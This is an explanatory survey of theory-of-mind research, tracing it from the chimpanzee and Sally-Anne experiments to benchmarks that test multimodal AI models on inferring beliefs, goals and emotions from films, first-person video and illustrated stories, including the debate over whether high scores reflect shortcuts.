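# Theory-of-mind reasoning in multimodal foundation models

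## What does it mean for a model to reason about other minds?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and perceptions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), someone uses it when they watch a woman rummage in her purse and think "she wants her phone and believes it is in there". Psychologists have studied the ability in apes and children since the 1970s. More recently, computer scientists have given the same kinds of test to large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue a text. Many of these models now also take images or video, and papers call them vision-language models (VLMs) or multimodal large language models (MLLMs). Such a model can be given a film of two people in a kitchen and a written question about what one of them thinks.

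### From a chimpanzee to Sally and Anne

The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They chose the word "theory" because mental states can't be observed directly and have to be inferred, and because a system of these inferences can be used to predict behaviour. Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched four thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get at bananas that hung too high, lay outside the bars or sat behind a box. The trainer froze the last five seconds, gave her two photographs, one showing the solution, and left the room. Sarah picked the right photograph on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on one problem, in which the man had to unload cement blocks from the box before he could move it.

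The founding experiment used video and pictures, and it did not establish why Sarah chose correctly. She was not just matching objects, since every object appeared in every scene. But she might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or she might have understood what the man wanted and picked what she would have done in his place, without any idea of what he knew. Premack and Woodruff preferred the explanation that she attributed both a purpose and knowledge to him, but they conceded that this experiment could not rule out the others.

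The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others pointed out, as Bloom and German (2000) recount, that one can often predict what people will do from the state of the world alone. If a hungry person is searching for food and the chocolate is in the basket, anyone who knows where the chocolate is can reasonably guess that the person will look there. The guess fails only when the searcher is wrong about where the chocolate is.

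In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested whether children could reason about a character's mistaken belief. Children saw a character put an object in one place, then saw it moved to another while the character was away. They were asked where the character would look for it on returning. This is a false-belief task, in which the right answer depends on a character's outdated belief rather than the true state of the world. According to the abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of two stories, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, because the 4–6-year-olds who answered incorrectly could still recall the original place about 80% of the time.

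Two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith acted out the story with dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk, Anne moves it to her own box, and Sally comes back. The experimenter then asks the child, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" In their study, 23 of the 27 children without a diagnosis and 12 of the 14 children with Down syndrome answered correctly, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children did. The Sally-Anne test became the best-known form of the task.

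Younger children systematically name the place where the object really is, an error that Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, call reality bias. It is one kind of egocentric error, in which someone answers or acts from their own view when the task calls for another person's. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Some think three-year-olds have no concept of a belief that can differ from reality, while others think they have the concept but cannot suppress the more obvious answer.

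### One scene, told and drawn

A story used by Arslan and colleagues is a good example. A mother gives chocolate to Murat but not to his sister Ayla. Murat eats some, puts the rest in a drawer and leaves the room. Ayla, who is upset, moves the chocolate to the toy box. Murat comes back and says he wants his chocolate. Where will he look for it?

Murat will look in the drawer. The text gives, in order, every fact needed to answer the question. The reader only has to add that Murat cannot know about a change he did not witness, and that he will act on what he believes.

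Now suppose that the same story arrives as a row of pictures without captions.

| What the answer depends on | In the text | In the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| It is the same boy throughout | The name "Murat" recurs | Similar face and clothes from one picture to the next |
| The chocolate changes place | A sentence reports it | Ayla's hand at the drawer, then at the toy box |
| Murat does not see this | "Murat leaves the room" | Ayla alone, the door shut |
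| Murat wants the chocolate | He says so | He comes in and reaches towards the furniture |

A model has to infer who saw what in a picture from doors, gaze and obstacles. It has to apply the rule that a person sees an object if and only if the person's eyes are open and aimed roughly at it, and nothing stands in the way. Children grasp this rule early in the preschool years, according to Flavell (1999) in *Cognitive Development*. The model must then remember what it inferred, since Murat's belief depends on a moment that is no longer in view when he returns.

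A small detail can reverse the answer. In a longer version of the story, Murat passes the window just as Ayla is moving the chocolate and sees her do it, so he will now go to the toy box. One sentence is enough to convey this in text, but a drawing may convey it only through a small face behind a window and the direction of its eyes. A model that misses the face will answer "drawer", which would be correct if Murat had not seen the move. A wrong answer to the picture version can therefore come from poor perception or from poor reasoning about minds, whereas the text version tests mostly the reasoning.

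### Beliefs about beliefs

Murat's belief about the chocolate is a first-order belief. Ayla's belief about what Murat believes is a second-order belief, and the nesting can continue. Premack and Woodruff put the comfortable limit for humans at about four steps.

If Murat watches through the window without Ayla noticing, the task becomes second-order. The right answer to where Ayla thinks Murat will look is "in the drawer", although Murat knows the chocolate is in the toy box. The wrong answer, "toy box", is hard to interpret because it fits both the real location and Murat's belief. Arslan and colleagues therefore used a version in which the mother finds the chocolate while both children are out and moves it to the TV stand. Each answer then indicates a different depth of reasoning, since "TV stand" is the real location, "toy box" is Murat's belief, and "drawer" is Ayla's belief about Murat's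 belief. Of the answers from 72 children aged five and six, 17% were right. Among the wrong answers, 65% followed Murat's belief and 29% followed reality. Most of these children could reason about Murat's belief, but not about Ayla's belief about it. Children generally pass first-order tasks at around four and second-order tasks one to three years later.

### Seeing that, and seeing how

Beliefs of this kind depend on what people saw. Psychologists divide visual perspective-taking into two levels: Level 1 is judging whether another person can see something, and Level 2 is judging how it looks from their position. *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking* (Surtees, Apperly and Samson, 2013) describes the classic demonstration. When three-year-olds see the cat side of a card with a dog on the back, they know that an adult sitting opposite sees the dog. But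 when a picture of a turtle lies flat on the table, they cannot say that it looks upside down to the adult.

The two levels seem to require different mental processes. Level 1 only requires tracing a line from the eyes to the object. To study level 2, Surtees and colleagues showed 40 students a figure in a room with a numeral on a block. One randomly assigned group judged how the numeral looked to the figure (a 6 from one side is a 9 from the other), and the other judged whether the block was to the figure's left or right. Both tasks became harder the further the figure's viewpoint was turned from the student's own. In a second experiment, the difficulty of both tasks also depended on how participants had turned their own bodies, as if they were imagining themselves in the figure's position.

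That result fits simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. The main rival is theory-theory, which holds that people have an informal theory of how beliefs and desires produce action. A third account proposes specialised mechanisms that mature in the brain. Flavell found theory-theory the most persuasive but expected a good account to borrow from all three.

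Correctly answering "is the book on his left?" requires only geometry, not attributing any experience to him, because a book can also lie to the left of a sleeping man or a chair. Murat's case needs only level 1, plus memory of what he saw.

### Beliefs and intentions

Inferring a belief means tracking what information reached a person and when, while inferring an intention means working out what the person's movements are for, even when they fail. Flavell reports that 18-month-olds who watch an adult try and fail to pull two objects apart can tell what the adult was trying to do, years before children pass false-belief tasks. Intention also differs from outcome. At four or five, children understand that someone who reaches for one toy and gets a better one by luck still intended to get the first.

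In practice, inferring what someone believes depends on inferring what they want, and vice versa. Suppose Murat walks to the drawer and opens it. If he wants the chocolate, he believes it is there. If he saw Ayla move it out, he may be looking for something else, or he may be pretending not to know so that she will not suspect him. His movement is the same in each case, so a single frame of it provides little evidence of what he believes or wants.

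### How a multimodal model works

Most multimodal models consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) summarizes what they do as encoding, reasoning and decoding.

According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches leaves 256, which the projector converts into the form that the language model uses for text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the converted vectors are called visual tokens. Each covers a square 56 pixels wide. In a wide shot of a room, a whole face may fit inside one square, and the model can use the direction of the eyes only if the averaging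 preserves it.

Video adds a limit in time. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026)

 reports, takes at most 120 evenly spaced frames from a video, however long it is, and turns them into about 11,000 tokens. For a ten-minute video that is one frame every five seconds, and a glance through a window can fall between two of them. Qwen3-VL, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, adds short text markers that give the time of the frames, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains.

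The visual tokens and the tokens of the question then form one sequence, which passes through a stack of layers (34 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model). Each layer contains attention heads, small units that move information between positions in the sequence. For a given position, a head computes how relevant each earlier position is and copies over a mixture of information from those positions, weighted by relevance. A head could, for example, bring information about the closed door to the position of the word "Murat" in the question. Other units in the layer then transform the information at each position.

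After the last layer the model produces a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. *LRCP* (2026) writes the probability of a whole answer $Y$ of $L$ tokens, given visual tokens $F^v$ and text tokens $F^t$, as

$$p(Y \mid F^v, F^t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid F^v, F^t, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}).$$

Each token depends on the images, the question and everything the model has written so far, so writing intermediate reasoning before the answer can improve the answer. This reasoning is called a chain of thought, and a model writes it because a user prompted it to or because its developers trained it to. If the model first writes "Murat was outside when Ayla moved the chocolate", that sentence becomes input for the answer. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning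 (rewarding outputs that lead to good results). The text of its reasoning for one answer is its reasoning trace. The trace can influence the answer, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it does, or that the trace includes the other influences on the answer. A trace's faithfulness is how far it reflects what actually produced the answer.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Researchers have no agreed formal definition of theory of mind in machines. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) criticizes earlier work for building systems before defining the goal. It proposes several principles, including that a model of other minds should keep updating with experience. Most researchers rely on tests instead, which makes it important to specify what claim a test result is meant to support.

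Suppose a model receives the drawn story, without the window, and answers "drawer". Saying that the model answers correctly is a claim about its output. The evidence for that claim is a score over many scenes, preferably including pairs in which one detail, such as the face at the window, changes the right answer. Sarah's 21 out of 24 was evidence of this kind. But the rule "name the place where the object was first" also gives "drawer", without referring to Murat at all. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it gives the right answers on a test without any reasoning about mental states.

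A stronger claim is that the model internally represents Murat's belief. If so, its internal activity should differ depending on whether Murat believes the chocolate is in the drawer or in the toy box, even when the chocolate's real position is the same. Researchers look for such differences with probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's activity. This claim is closer to what psychologists mean by theory of mind, which Rakoczy (2022), in *Foundations of theory of mind and its development in early childhood*, defines as a conceptual capacity to understand people as agents with subjective mental states. It is also harder to establish. Flavell describes a long dispute over whether one-year-olds represent inner states at all or only regularities in how people behave. Researchers can inspect a model's activity directly, but a probe might still be detecting only that Murat was last near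 the drawer, rather than what he believes.

A probe can read information that plays no part in what the model does next, so further evidence is needed to show that the model uses the representation when it acts. Researchers can change the internal activity and see whether behaviour changes with it, as in steering, or they can set a task in which the belief matters but nobody asks about it. Wimmer and Perner did something close to the second. They told the children that the character now wanted either to inform a friend or to deceive a rival about where the object was. Children who had answered the search question correctly also got this right 85% of the time, expecting the character to send the friend to the old, empty place and the rival to the place where the object now was.

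For a model, the equivalent might be a household assistant that hears Murat say "I'm going to get my chocolate" and has to decide whether to tell him that the chocolate has been moved. Correct answers to direct questions do not show what the assistant will do in that situation. In the Director Task, where a participant follows instructions from someone who cannot see every object, the participant can correctly report what that person sees and still fail to act on it.

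## How well do models infer beliefs and intentions from pictures and video?

The best models now answer questions about other people's minds more accurately than people do on some illustrated tests, but score 25 to 40 points lower than people on others. The gap is large when a model has to get the relevant facts from video or work out how several people influence one another. It disappears on one test where the text already contains every fact. All these scores are for answers to direct questions.

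### Short films

*MOMENTS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoMentS, a test built from 168 short films with human actors. Sixteen annotators, most of them students of psychology or social science, watched the films in full and wrote 2,335 questions with four options each. The questions fall into seven categories: intentions, desires, emotions, beliefs, knowledge, percepts (what a character can see or hear) and non-literal communication, such as sarcasm and white lies. One percept question is why a woman fails to protect herself from a man. The right answer is that she didn't see him come up behind her.

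Other questions need much more of the story. In one film a woman starts removing sticky notes, and the model has to choose her reason from these four:

- She wants to show that she no longer cares about the notes, since her family doesn't either.
- She wants to be positive, because her mood was starting to affect her daughter.
- She wants to live in the moment instead of fearing the future.
- She wants to look as if she has got over the news of her illness, so that her family will be optimistic.

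All four fit the movement of her hands. The first needs evidence from earlier scenes that her family has been indifferent, and the second needs evidence that her daughter has suffered. The third and fourth differ only in whether her calm is real or put on for others, which a viewer has to judge from how she carries herself. The annotators therefore marked body language as necessary for this question.

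The models received 64 evenly spaced frames and a transcript of the dialogue. The best model, LLaVA-Video-72B, scored 67.7% when given only the relevant scene (42 seconds on average) and 66.0% when given everything from the start of the film (about six and a half minutes). Random guessing would score 25%. Three people who answered a sample of 100 questions averaged 86.3%, and their majority vote was right 91% of the time.

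Newer models have not clearly closed this gap. In *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer 325 MoMentS questions directly. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 70.7%, ahead of Gemini 3.0 Flash at 64.8% and GPT-5.2 at 63.0%. These scores are not comparable with those on the full test. The order is surprising because Villa-Cueva and colleagues had used GPT-4o to flag sets of options in which it could guess the right answer, which should have put it at a disadvantage.

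### First-person video

*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings from cameras people wore while cooking, repairing things or working outdoors, and tests whether a model can infer what the wearer wants, believes and will do next. Nobody had asked the wearers what they were thinking, so the researchers inferred it from what the wearers did afterwards. They gave GPT-4-Turbo a timestamped written narration of a whole five-minute clip. GPT-4-Turbo picked a moment when the wearer started something new, then wrote the wearer's goal, the next three actions and the belief that explained them.

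The instructions to GPT-4-Turbo include an example in which the camera wearer picks up a pair of scissors at 3 minutes 18 seconds. The wearer's goal is to sew a piece of cloth, and they believe the thread is too thick for the needle's eye. Their next actions are to pick up the scissors, trim the thread and pass it through the needle.

Suppose a model watches this clip up to the scissors. The goal question has three options, and the needle, thread and cloth on the table are probably enough to answer it. The belief question has four, all of which suit someone who is sewing, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the wrong beliefs to fit the true goal, using only the narration up to that point. One wrong option might be that the cloth is too long, which would explain the scissors equally well. To reject it, the model must have noticed that the wearer tried and failed to thread the needle a few seconds earlier.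 The action question depends on the same detail, since someone who thinks the cloth is too long will cut the cloth. Li and colleagues describe a real case in which the wearer had already checked a lawn mower's oil tank, so the option that the oil was low was wrong, but only the earlier part of the video could show this.

The finished test has 351 questions about goals, 334 about beliefs and 354 about actions. Li and colleagues removed questions that language models could answer without the video, then checked the rest by hand. Four people unfamiliar with the project tried 225 of the questions and correctly answered about 88% of those on goals, 72% on beliefs and 78% on actions. Some of their errors may be due to the answer key, which accepts only the belief that GPT-4-Turbo inferred, although a person can hold several at once. They may also have had some unintended help on the action questions,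 because the last frames occasionally show the next action beginning.

*Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models with 24 frames and no narration. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 86.0% of the goals right, close to the human score, but only 46.7% of the beliefs and 40.1% of the actions. GPT-4o got 20.4% of the beliefs right, below the 25% expected from guessing.

### Several people at once

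Most of the people in those recordings are working alone, whereas *SoMi-ToM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers characters who cooperate or compete to make things in the building game Minecraft. It has 1,225 three-option questions on 363 images from a character's own viewpoint and 35 videos from outside. On average, models scored 40.1 points below people on the first-person questions and 26.4 points below on the third-person ones. The two sets differ in more than viewpoint, because the model has to infer someone's current state during the task in the first-person questions, but goals and behaviour from the complete recording in the third-person ones.

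Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling (2025), in *ToM-SSI*, simplified the pictures so that they could control exactly who knows what. Up to four agents stand on a grid, each with some of four pieces of information, and an agent hears another only if they stand close together. The 6,000 questions come in threes: what an agent perceived, what the agent therefore believes, and what the agent will do. In the cooperative tasks an agent wants both to learn and to share, so the value to agent $j$ of walking over to agent $k$ is

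$$U_j(k) = |\hat{I}_k \setminus I_j| + |I_j \setminus \hat{I}_k|,$$

where $I_j$ is the set of things $j$ knows and $\hat{I}_k$ is the set of things $j$ believes $k$ knows. The first term counts what $j$ can learn and the second what $j$ can pass on.

Suppose four cooks are collecting the ingredients of a dish. The first knows about bread and salad, and hears the second, who is nearby, mention tomato. The third knows about bread and meat, and the fourth about bread, tomato and meat. The first cook can learn one thing from either the third or the fourth, but can tell the third two things and the fourth only one. The values of approaching them are therefore 3 and 2, so the first cook should approach the third, who knows less. If a model misses that the first cook was close enough to hear "tomato", it gets values of 2 and 3 and picks the wrong person.

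Bortoletto and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that they performed significantly worse than people. The models struggled both to work out what an agent perceived and to infer from that what the agent believed. On some tasks, the largest models did worse than smaller ones.

*GroupToM-Bench*, by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), is about groups that make decisions none of their members wanted. In the Abilene paradox, for example, each member privately dislikes a plan but endorses it because everyone else seems to agree. The test has 240 scenarios, each with a dialogue and one picture that shows everyone's face and posture. Three levels of questions cover the beliefs, desires and intentions of individuals. Four more levels cover tension in the group, the effect of its rules and hierarchy, the outcome, and the reasons for it. In the multiple-choice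 questions, any combination of the four options may be right, so a random guess has a one in fifteen chance of being right.

Gemini 3 Pro averaged 77% on the three individual levels, and people averaged 90%. On the four group levels, Gemini 3 Pro fell to 56% while people stayed at 89%. When asked to predict outcomes, the models tended to choose a sensible consensus. GPT-5 graded the open-ended answers, and its grades agreed only moderately with experts' grades (a correlation of 0.76). Grading error doesn't explain the gap, though, because on outcome prediction, which has fixed options, the best model scored 48.6% and people scored 89.2%.

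### Illustrated stories

The results look very different in *CoMMET*, which Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) based on picture-book tasks that psychologists use. The benchmark has 591 stories with 1,976 open-ended questions. In one story, Leo tells his mother in a toy shop that he wants a red race car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot, but she doesn't hear him. The cars are sold out, so she buys a robot and apologises that the shop didn't have the toy he asked for. Leo is sad, and then surprised when he opens the bag. To explain his surprise, a model has to infer that Leo thought his mother knew he wanted the robot. A story counts as correct only if every answer in it is right, although the model gets a hint after some of its answers.

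For 399 of the stories, the text contains everything needed to answer. On these stories, with the pictures included, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 92.5%, GPT-5.4 scored 88.0%, GPT-4o scored 82.5% and people scored 81.0%.

The other 192 stories cannot be solved without the picture. In one such scenario, leaves hide the biggest apple on a tree from a grandfather. When his grandchild asks for the big apple, he picks the medium one, which is the biggest he can see. A pilot with the original picture-book tasks suggests such stories are harder for models. Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best model in that pilot, solved 29 of 31 stories that relied on text but only 5 of 8 that relied on images.

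| Test | Material | Size | Chance | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoMentS | Short films with transcripts | 2,335 questions | 25% | 86% | 68% (LLaVA-Video-72B) |
| EgoToM, goals | First-person video | 351 questions | 33% | 88% | 87% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) |
| EgoToM, beliefs | First-person video | 334 questions | 25% | 72% | 47% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| EgoToM, next actions | First-person video | 354 questions | 25% | 78% | 42% (GPT-4-Turbo) |
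| GroupToM-Bench, individuals | Dialogue and one picture | 240 scenarios | 7% | 90% | 77% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| GroupToM-Bench, groups | Dialogue and one picture | The same 240 scenarios | 7% where there are options | 89% | 56% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| CoMMET, text complete | Illustrated stories | 399 stories | Open answers | 81% | 92% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

Only the CoMMET row includes models from 2026. The MoMentS and EgoToM results are out of date, and a current model might do considerably better on both.

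### Goals, beliefs and emotions

EgoToM has the largest gap in scores between kinds of mental state. Its goal questions have three options and its belief questions have four, so a fair comparison has to adjust for guessing. One way is to compute $(s - c)/(100 - c)$, where $s$ is the percentage score and $c$ is the chance level, so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash drops from 0.79 on goals to 0.29 on beliefs, a much larger drop than that of people, who go from 0.82 to 0.63.

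Part of the reason is that the goals are broad. "To sew a piece of cloth" is true throughout the clip, so almost any frame helps, whereas the belief about the thread depends on a few seconds. The answer options also help. Liu and colleagues had models answer in their own words, and two other models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. Of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers about goals, 75.5% were true, but only 35.3% were informative and 20.2% were both. Of its answers about beliefs, 28.1% were both, so the large lead for goals disappeared when the model had to supply the detail itself.

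*MovieGraph-ToM*, by Wei, Ni and colleagues, found a similar difference between choosing and explaining in a much larger test, with about 65,600 questions on 30 feature films. Models were given up to five frames and the relevant part of the script. Models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 often picked the right answer but could not explain it coherently. They also did much worse when the wrong options were well crafted. The scoring may exaggerate the problem with explanations, though. An open answer passed only if its combined score reached 0.7, and 30% of that score came from word overlap with a reference answer, so an explanation that the judge rated 0.9 would fail if its overlap was only 0.2. The results are also limited evidence about beliefs, since only 1.8% of the questions are in the belief-reasoning category, compared with 19.3% for emotions and 15.8% for intentions.

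Emotions are generally among the easiest states for models to infer. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 both got every emotion story in CoMMET right. In MoMentS, smaller models did notably better on emotions and intentions when they were given only the relevant scene rather than a longer clip, which suggests that much of the answer can be inferred from the faces and gestures in that scene. Beliefs and percepts were the hardest categories with both long and short clips.

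But models sometimes do better on beliefs than on intentions. With the pictures included, GPT-5.4 got 96% of CoMMET's belief stories and 86% of its intention stories right. In GroupToM-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro scored 79% on individual beliefs and 74% on individual intentions. *Who Knows What* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 with a specialised method got 98% of the belief questions and 89% of the social-goal questions right on MuMA-ToM, a test on household scenes in video and text. All three tests supply text that reports much of what happened. Models seem to have less trouble reasoning about a belief than working out from video alone what the belief should be.

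Stories that combine mental states are also difficult, even in text. On stories like Leo's, which combine a second-order belief with a desire, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57% without pictures and 29% with them, while people scored 25% either way. The steps between the scores suggest there are only 21 such stories, so the drop is probably six stories.

### Taking away the pictures, the sound or the words

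If a model's score barely changes when the pictures are gone, its answers can't owe much to them. MoMentS allows a fairly precise estimate, because Villa-Cueva and colleagues ran the same models with different parts of the input. For LLaVA-Video-7B and the relevant scene only, the results were:

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 25.0% |
| The question and options | 40.1% |
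| Also the transcript | 45.6% |
| Also the video frames | 52.0% |

Of the 27 points above chance, 15 come from the wording of the questions and options, 5.5 from the dialogue and 6.4 from the pictures. Pictures help larger models by a similar amount, adding 5.6 points for LLaVA-Video-72B and 9.3 for InternVL2.5 78B. Longer clips mostly reduce this gain. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 3.3 points lower with frames from the whole film up to the question than with the transcript alone.

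Pictures helped most on questions that depend on visible cues. They added 7.9 points on questions that depend on body language and 6.5 on those that depend on faces or gaze, but only 3.6 on those that depend on how something is said. This pattern indicates that the models use visual information about people, though not much of it. Using 96 frames instead of 64 brought no consistent improvement. The study does not show how much the pictures could help, because its human participants always had both picture and sound.

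Some of the gain from the pictures may come from reading subtitles, which appear in the picture in most of the 24 non-English films. The pictures raised the average score of the models that take video and text by 8.8 points in these films, compared with 5.6 in the English films. LLaVA-Video-7B gained 14.9 points and 4.9 points, respectively.

Audio adds little beyond a transcript. Without pictures, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 48.5% with the audio of the relevant scene and 45.8% with a transcript. With pictures, it scored 55.6% with audio and 56.2% with a transcript, so the small advantage of audio disappeared. These models apparently could not make much use of tone of voice, which ought to help with sarcasm and hidden feelings.

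EgoToM shows that frames can also contain information that a text leaves out. When Li and colleagues cut the input to a single moment, models did better with the last frame than with the last line of narration. In one clip, the frame showed the wearer reaching for scissors, which the narration did not mention. This changed with more context. Longer narrations helped models considerably, but longer videos hardly helped, partly because models got the same number of frames however long the video was.

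In CoMMET, people's scores rose from 76.1% to 81.0% when they saw the illustrations, even though the text of these stories was complete without them. GPT-4o, an older model, gained 3.8 points, while GPT-5.4 gained half a point and Claude Opus 4.7 lost slightly less than one. Because the strongest models scored about as well without the pictures, a high score on illustrated stories is weak evidence that a model can infer mental states from images. Their flat scores don't show that they ignore pictures, though, since they had little room to improve on these stories.

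Early results on video need the same caution. *Through the Theory of Mind's Eye* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that Video-ChatGPT scored 39.6% on Social-IQ 2.0, a four-option test on YouTube clips, and 47.2% after extra training. Villa-Cueva and colleagues (2025) found that four newer models scored between 51% and 56% on that test's development set without any video, sound or transcript.

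### Other cultures

Nearly all of this material is Western. Of the 168 films in MoMentS, 144 are in English, and the annotators came from Canada and Mexico. The models did no worse overall on the non-English films, but subtitles were visible on screen, so this is little evidence of whether the models can interpret unfamiliar customs.

Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, tested ten models from 2023 to 2025 on 5,095 questions about photographs of rituals, clothing, gestures and social occasions from many countries. People chose the photographs and reviewed the descriptions and questions, which GPT-4.1 helped to write. The best model scored 93.9%. The models were strong at naming emotions, but their scores on false-belief questions ranged from 19.2% to 83.0%. Such questions are especially difficult with a single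 photograph, because it cannot show what someone saw earlier.

The high overall scores probably overstate what the models understand about these cultures. Al Nazi and colleagues point out that the wrong options were often negative, and that models tend to choose positive, socially constructive descriptions. A model could then choose "they feel proud and united" for a picture of a ceremony without identifying the ceremony. There is some reason to suspect this from CulturalVQA, an earlier test of factual knowledge and one of the sources of the photographs, on which GPT-4V answered between 43% and 72% of questions correctly, depending on the country.

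## Do high scores come from reasoning about minds or from shortcuts?

A model that always picks the most positive description of a ceremony can score well without inferring what anyone in it thinks. Researchers have worried about similar shortcuts in false-belief tests since 2023, when language models began to do well on them. Most of the evidence comes from text stories. The main exception is a pair of tests that combine video with text, and a trained model can answer most of the questions on one of them without the video.

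### The dispute of 2023

Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (February 2023) reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of 40 false-belief tasks, about as many as nine-year-old children do. Research assistants wrote the stories for the study, so the model could not have memorised them. Half followed the pattern of the Sally-Anne test. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The other half involved containers with misleading labels. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside and reads the label. When GPT-3.5 had to continue a sentence about what she believes is in the bag, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%.

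Kosinski suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning language. He also ruled out one very simple shortcut, just counting words. When he shuffled the words of the cat story 10,000 times, GPT-3.5 solved only 11% of the resulting versions.

The same month, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) altered small details in the two stories so that the correct answers were different. GPT-3.5 mostly still gave the old answers.

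| Change to the story | What the character should think | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam cannot read | Not necessarily chocolate | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| The cat's containers are transparent | Box | Original container (94%) |
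| The cat is on the containers, not in them | Box | Basket (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Box | Basket (97%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket (99%) |

The last change is especially informative because Mark put the cat in the box himself. A model that had learned from many similar stories that people look in the wrong place would probably answer "basket." Some of the other changes are less clear. The phone-call story still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which seems to conflict with the call.

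GPT-3.5 was also inconsistent. With the transparent bag, it gave "popcorn" a 58% probability when completing a sentence about what Sam loves eating. Ullman had first reported that "chocolate" was more probable, but he traced that result to an extra space mistakenly left in his prompt.

Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but cannot multiply 213 by 261, it has probably memorised answers, and a score of 99% would hide this. Kosinski replied that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks and that a few failures do not show how often a model fails. He added that a model might fail on the transparent bag because it does not understand transparency, rather than from an inability to reason about beliefs.

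Kosinski also made the test stricter in a revised version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023). Each false-belief story now came with three variants in which the character's belief is true, for example because Sam looks inside the bag. Each of these four stories also had a version with popcorn and chocolate swapped. To solve one task, a model had to answer all 16 questions about these stories correctly, so it could no longer succeed by assuming that the character is always wrong.

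GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski corrected the stories, and to 20% when he added the true-belief variants. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-olds, and Kosinski concluded that its answers were robust. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), gives the same final figures.

The stricter scoring may explain much of GPT-3.5's second fall, to 20%. Without the true-belief variants, a task has four questions instead of 16. If errors were independent, a model that solved 60% of the four-question tasks would solve only $0.6^4$, or 13%, of the 16-question tasks. The fall is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3.5 answered as if characters' beliefs were always false. GPT-4's result is better evidence against that shortcut, since by the same calculation it answered about 98% of the individual questions correctly, but it doesn't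 exclude other shortcuts. Pang, Pang and colleagues, in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), asked for further controls, like those used in animal research, to test whether learned associations could produce the same answers.

### People fail some altered stories too

Ullman assumed that his changes would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues tested this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) by giving 757 people one story each, with changes of this kind. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, as Ullman's results would suggest, but people also failed on half of the changes. Both people and models made almost no errors on ordinary false-belief stories, even new ones.

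So a wrong answer to an altered story does not prove that a model or a person cannot reason about beliefs. Models and people may still fail for different reasons. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether either group had stuck to a familiar script or had overlooked that people can see through glass.

Their results on another test show more clearly how a score can mislead. In one story, Lisa tells Jill that her curtains are horrible, not realising that Jill has just bought them. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The right answer to this question was "no" in every story, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "no". LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, answered all of these questions correctly in 14 of its 15 runs and did better than people, while GPT-4 did worse than people.

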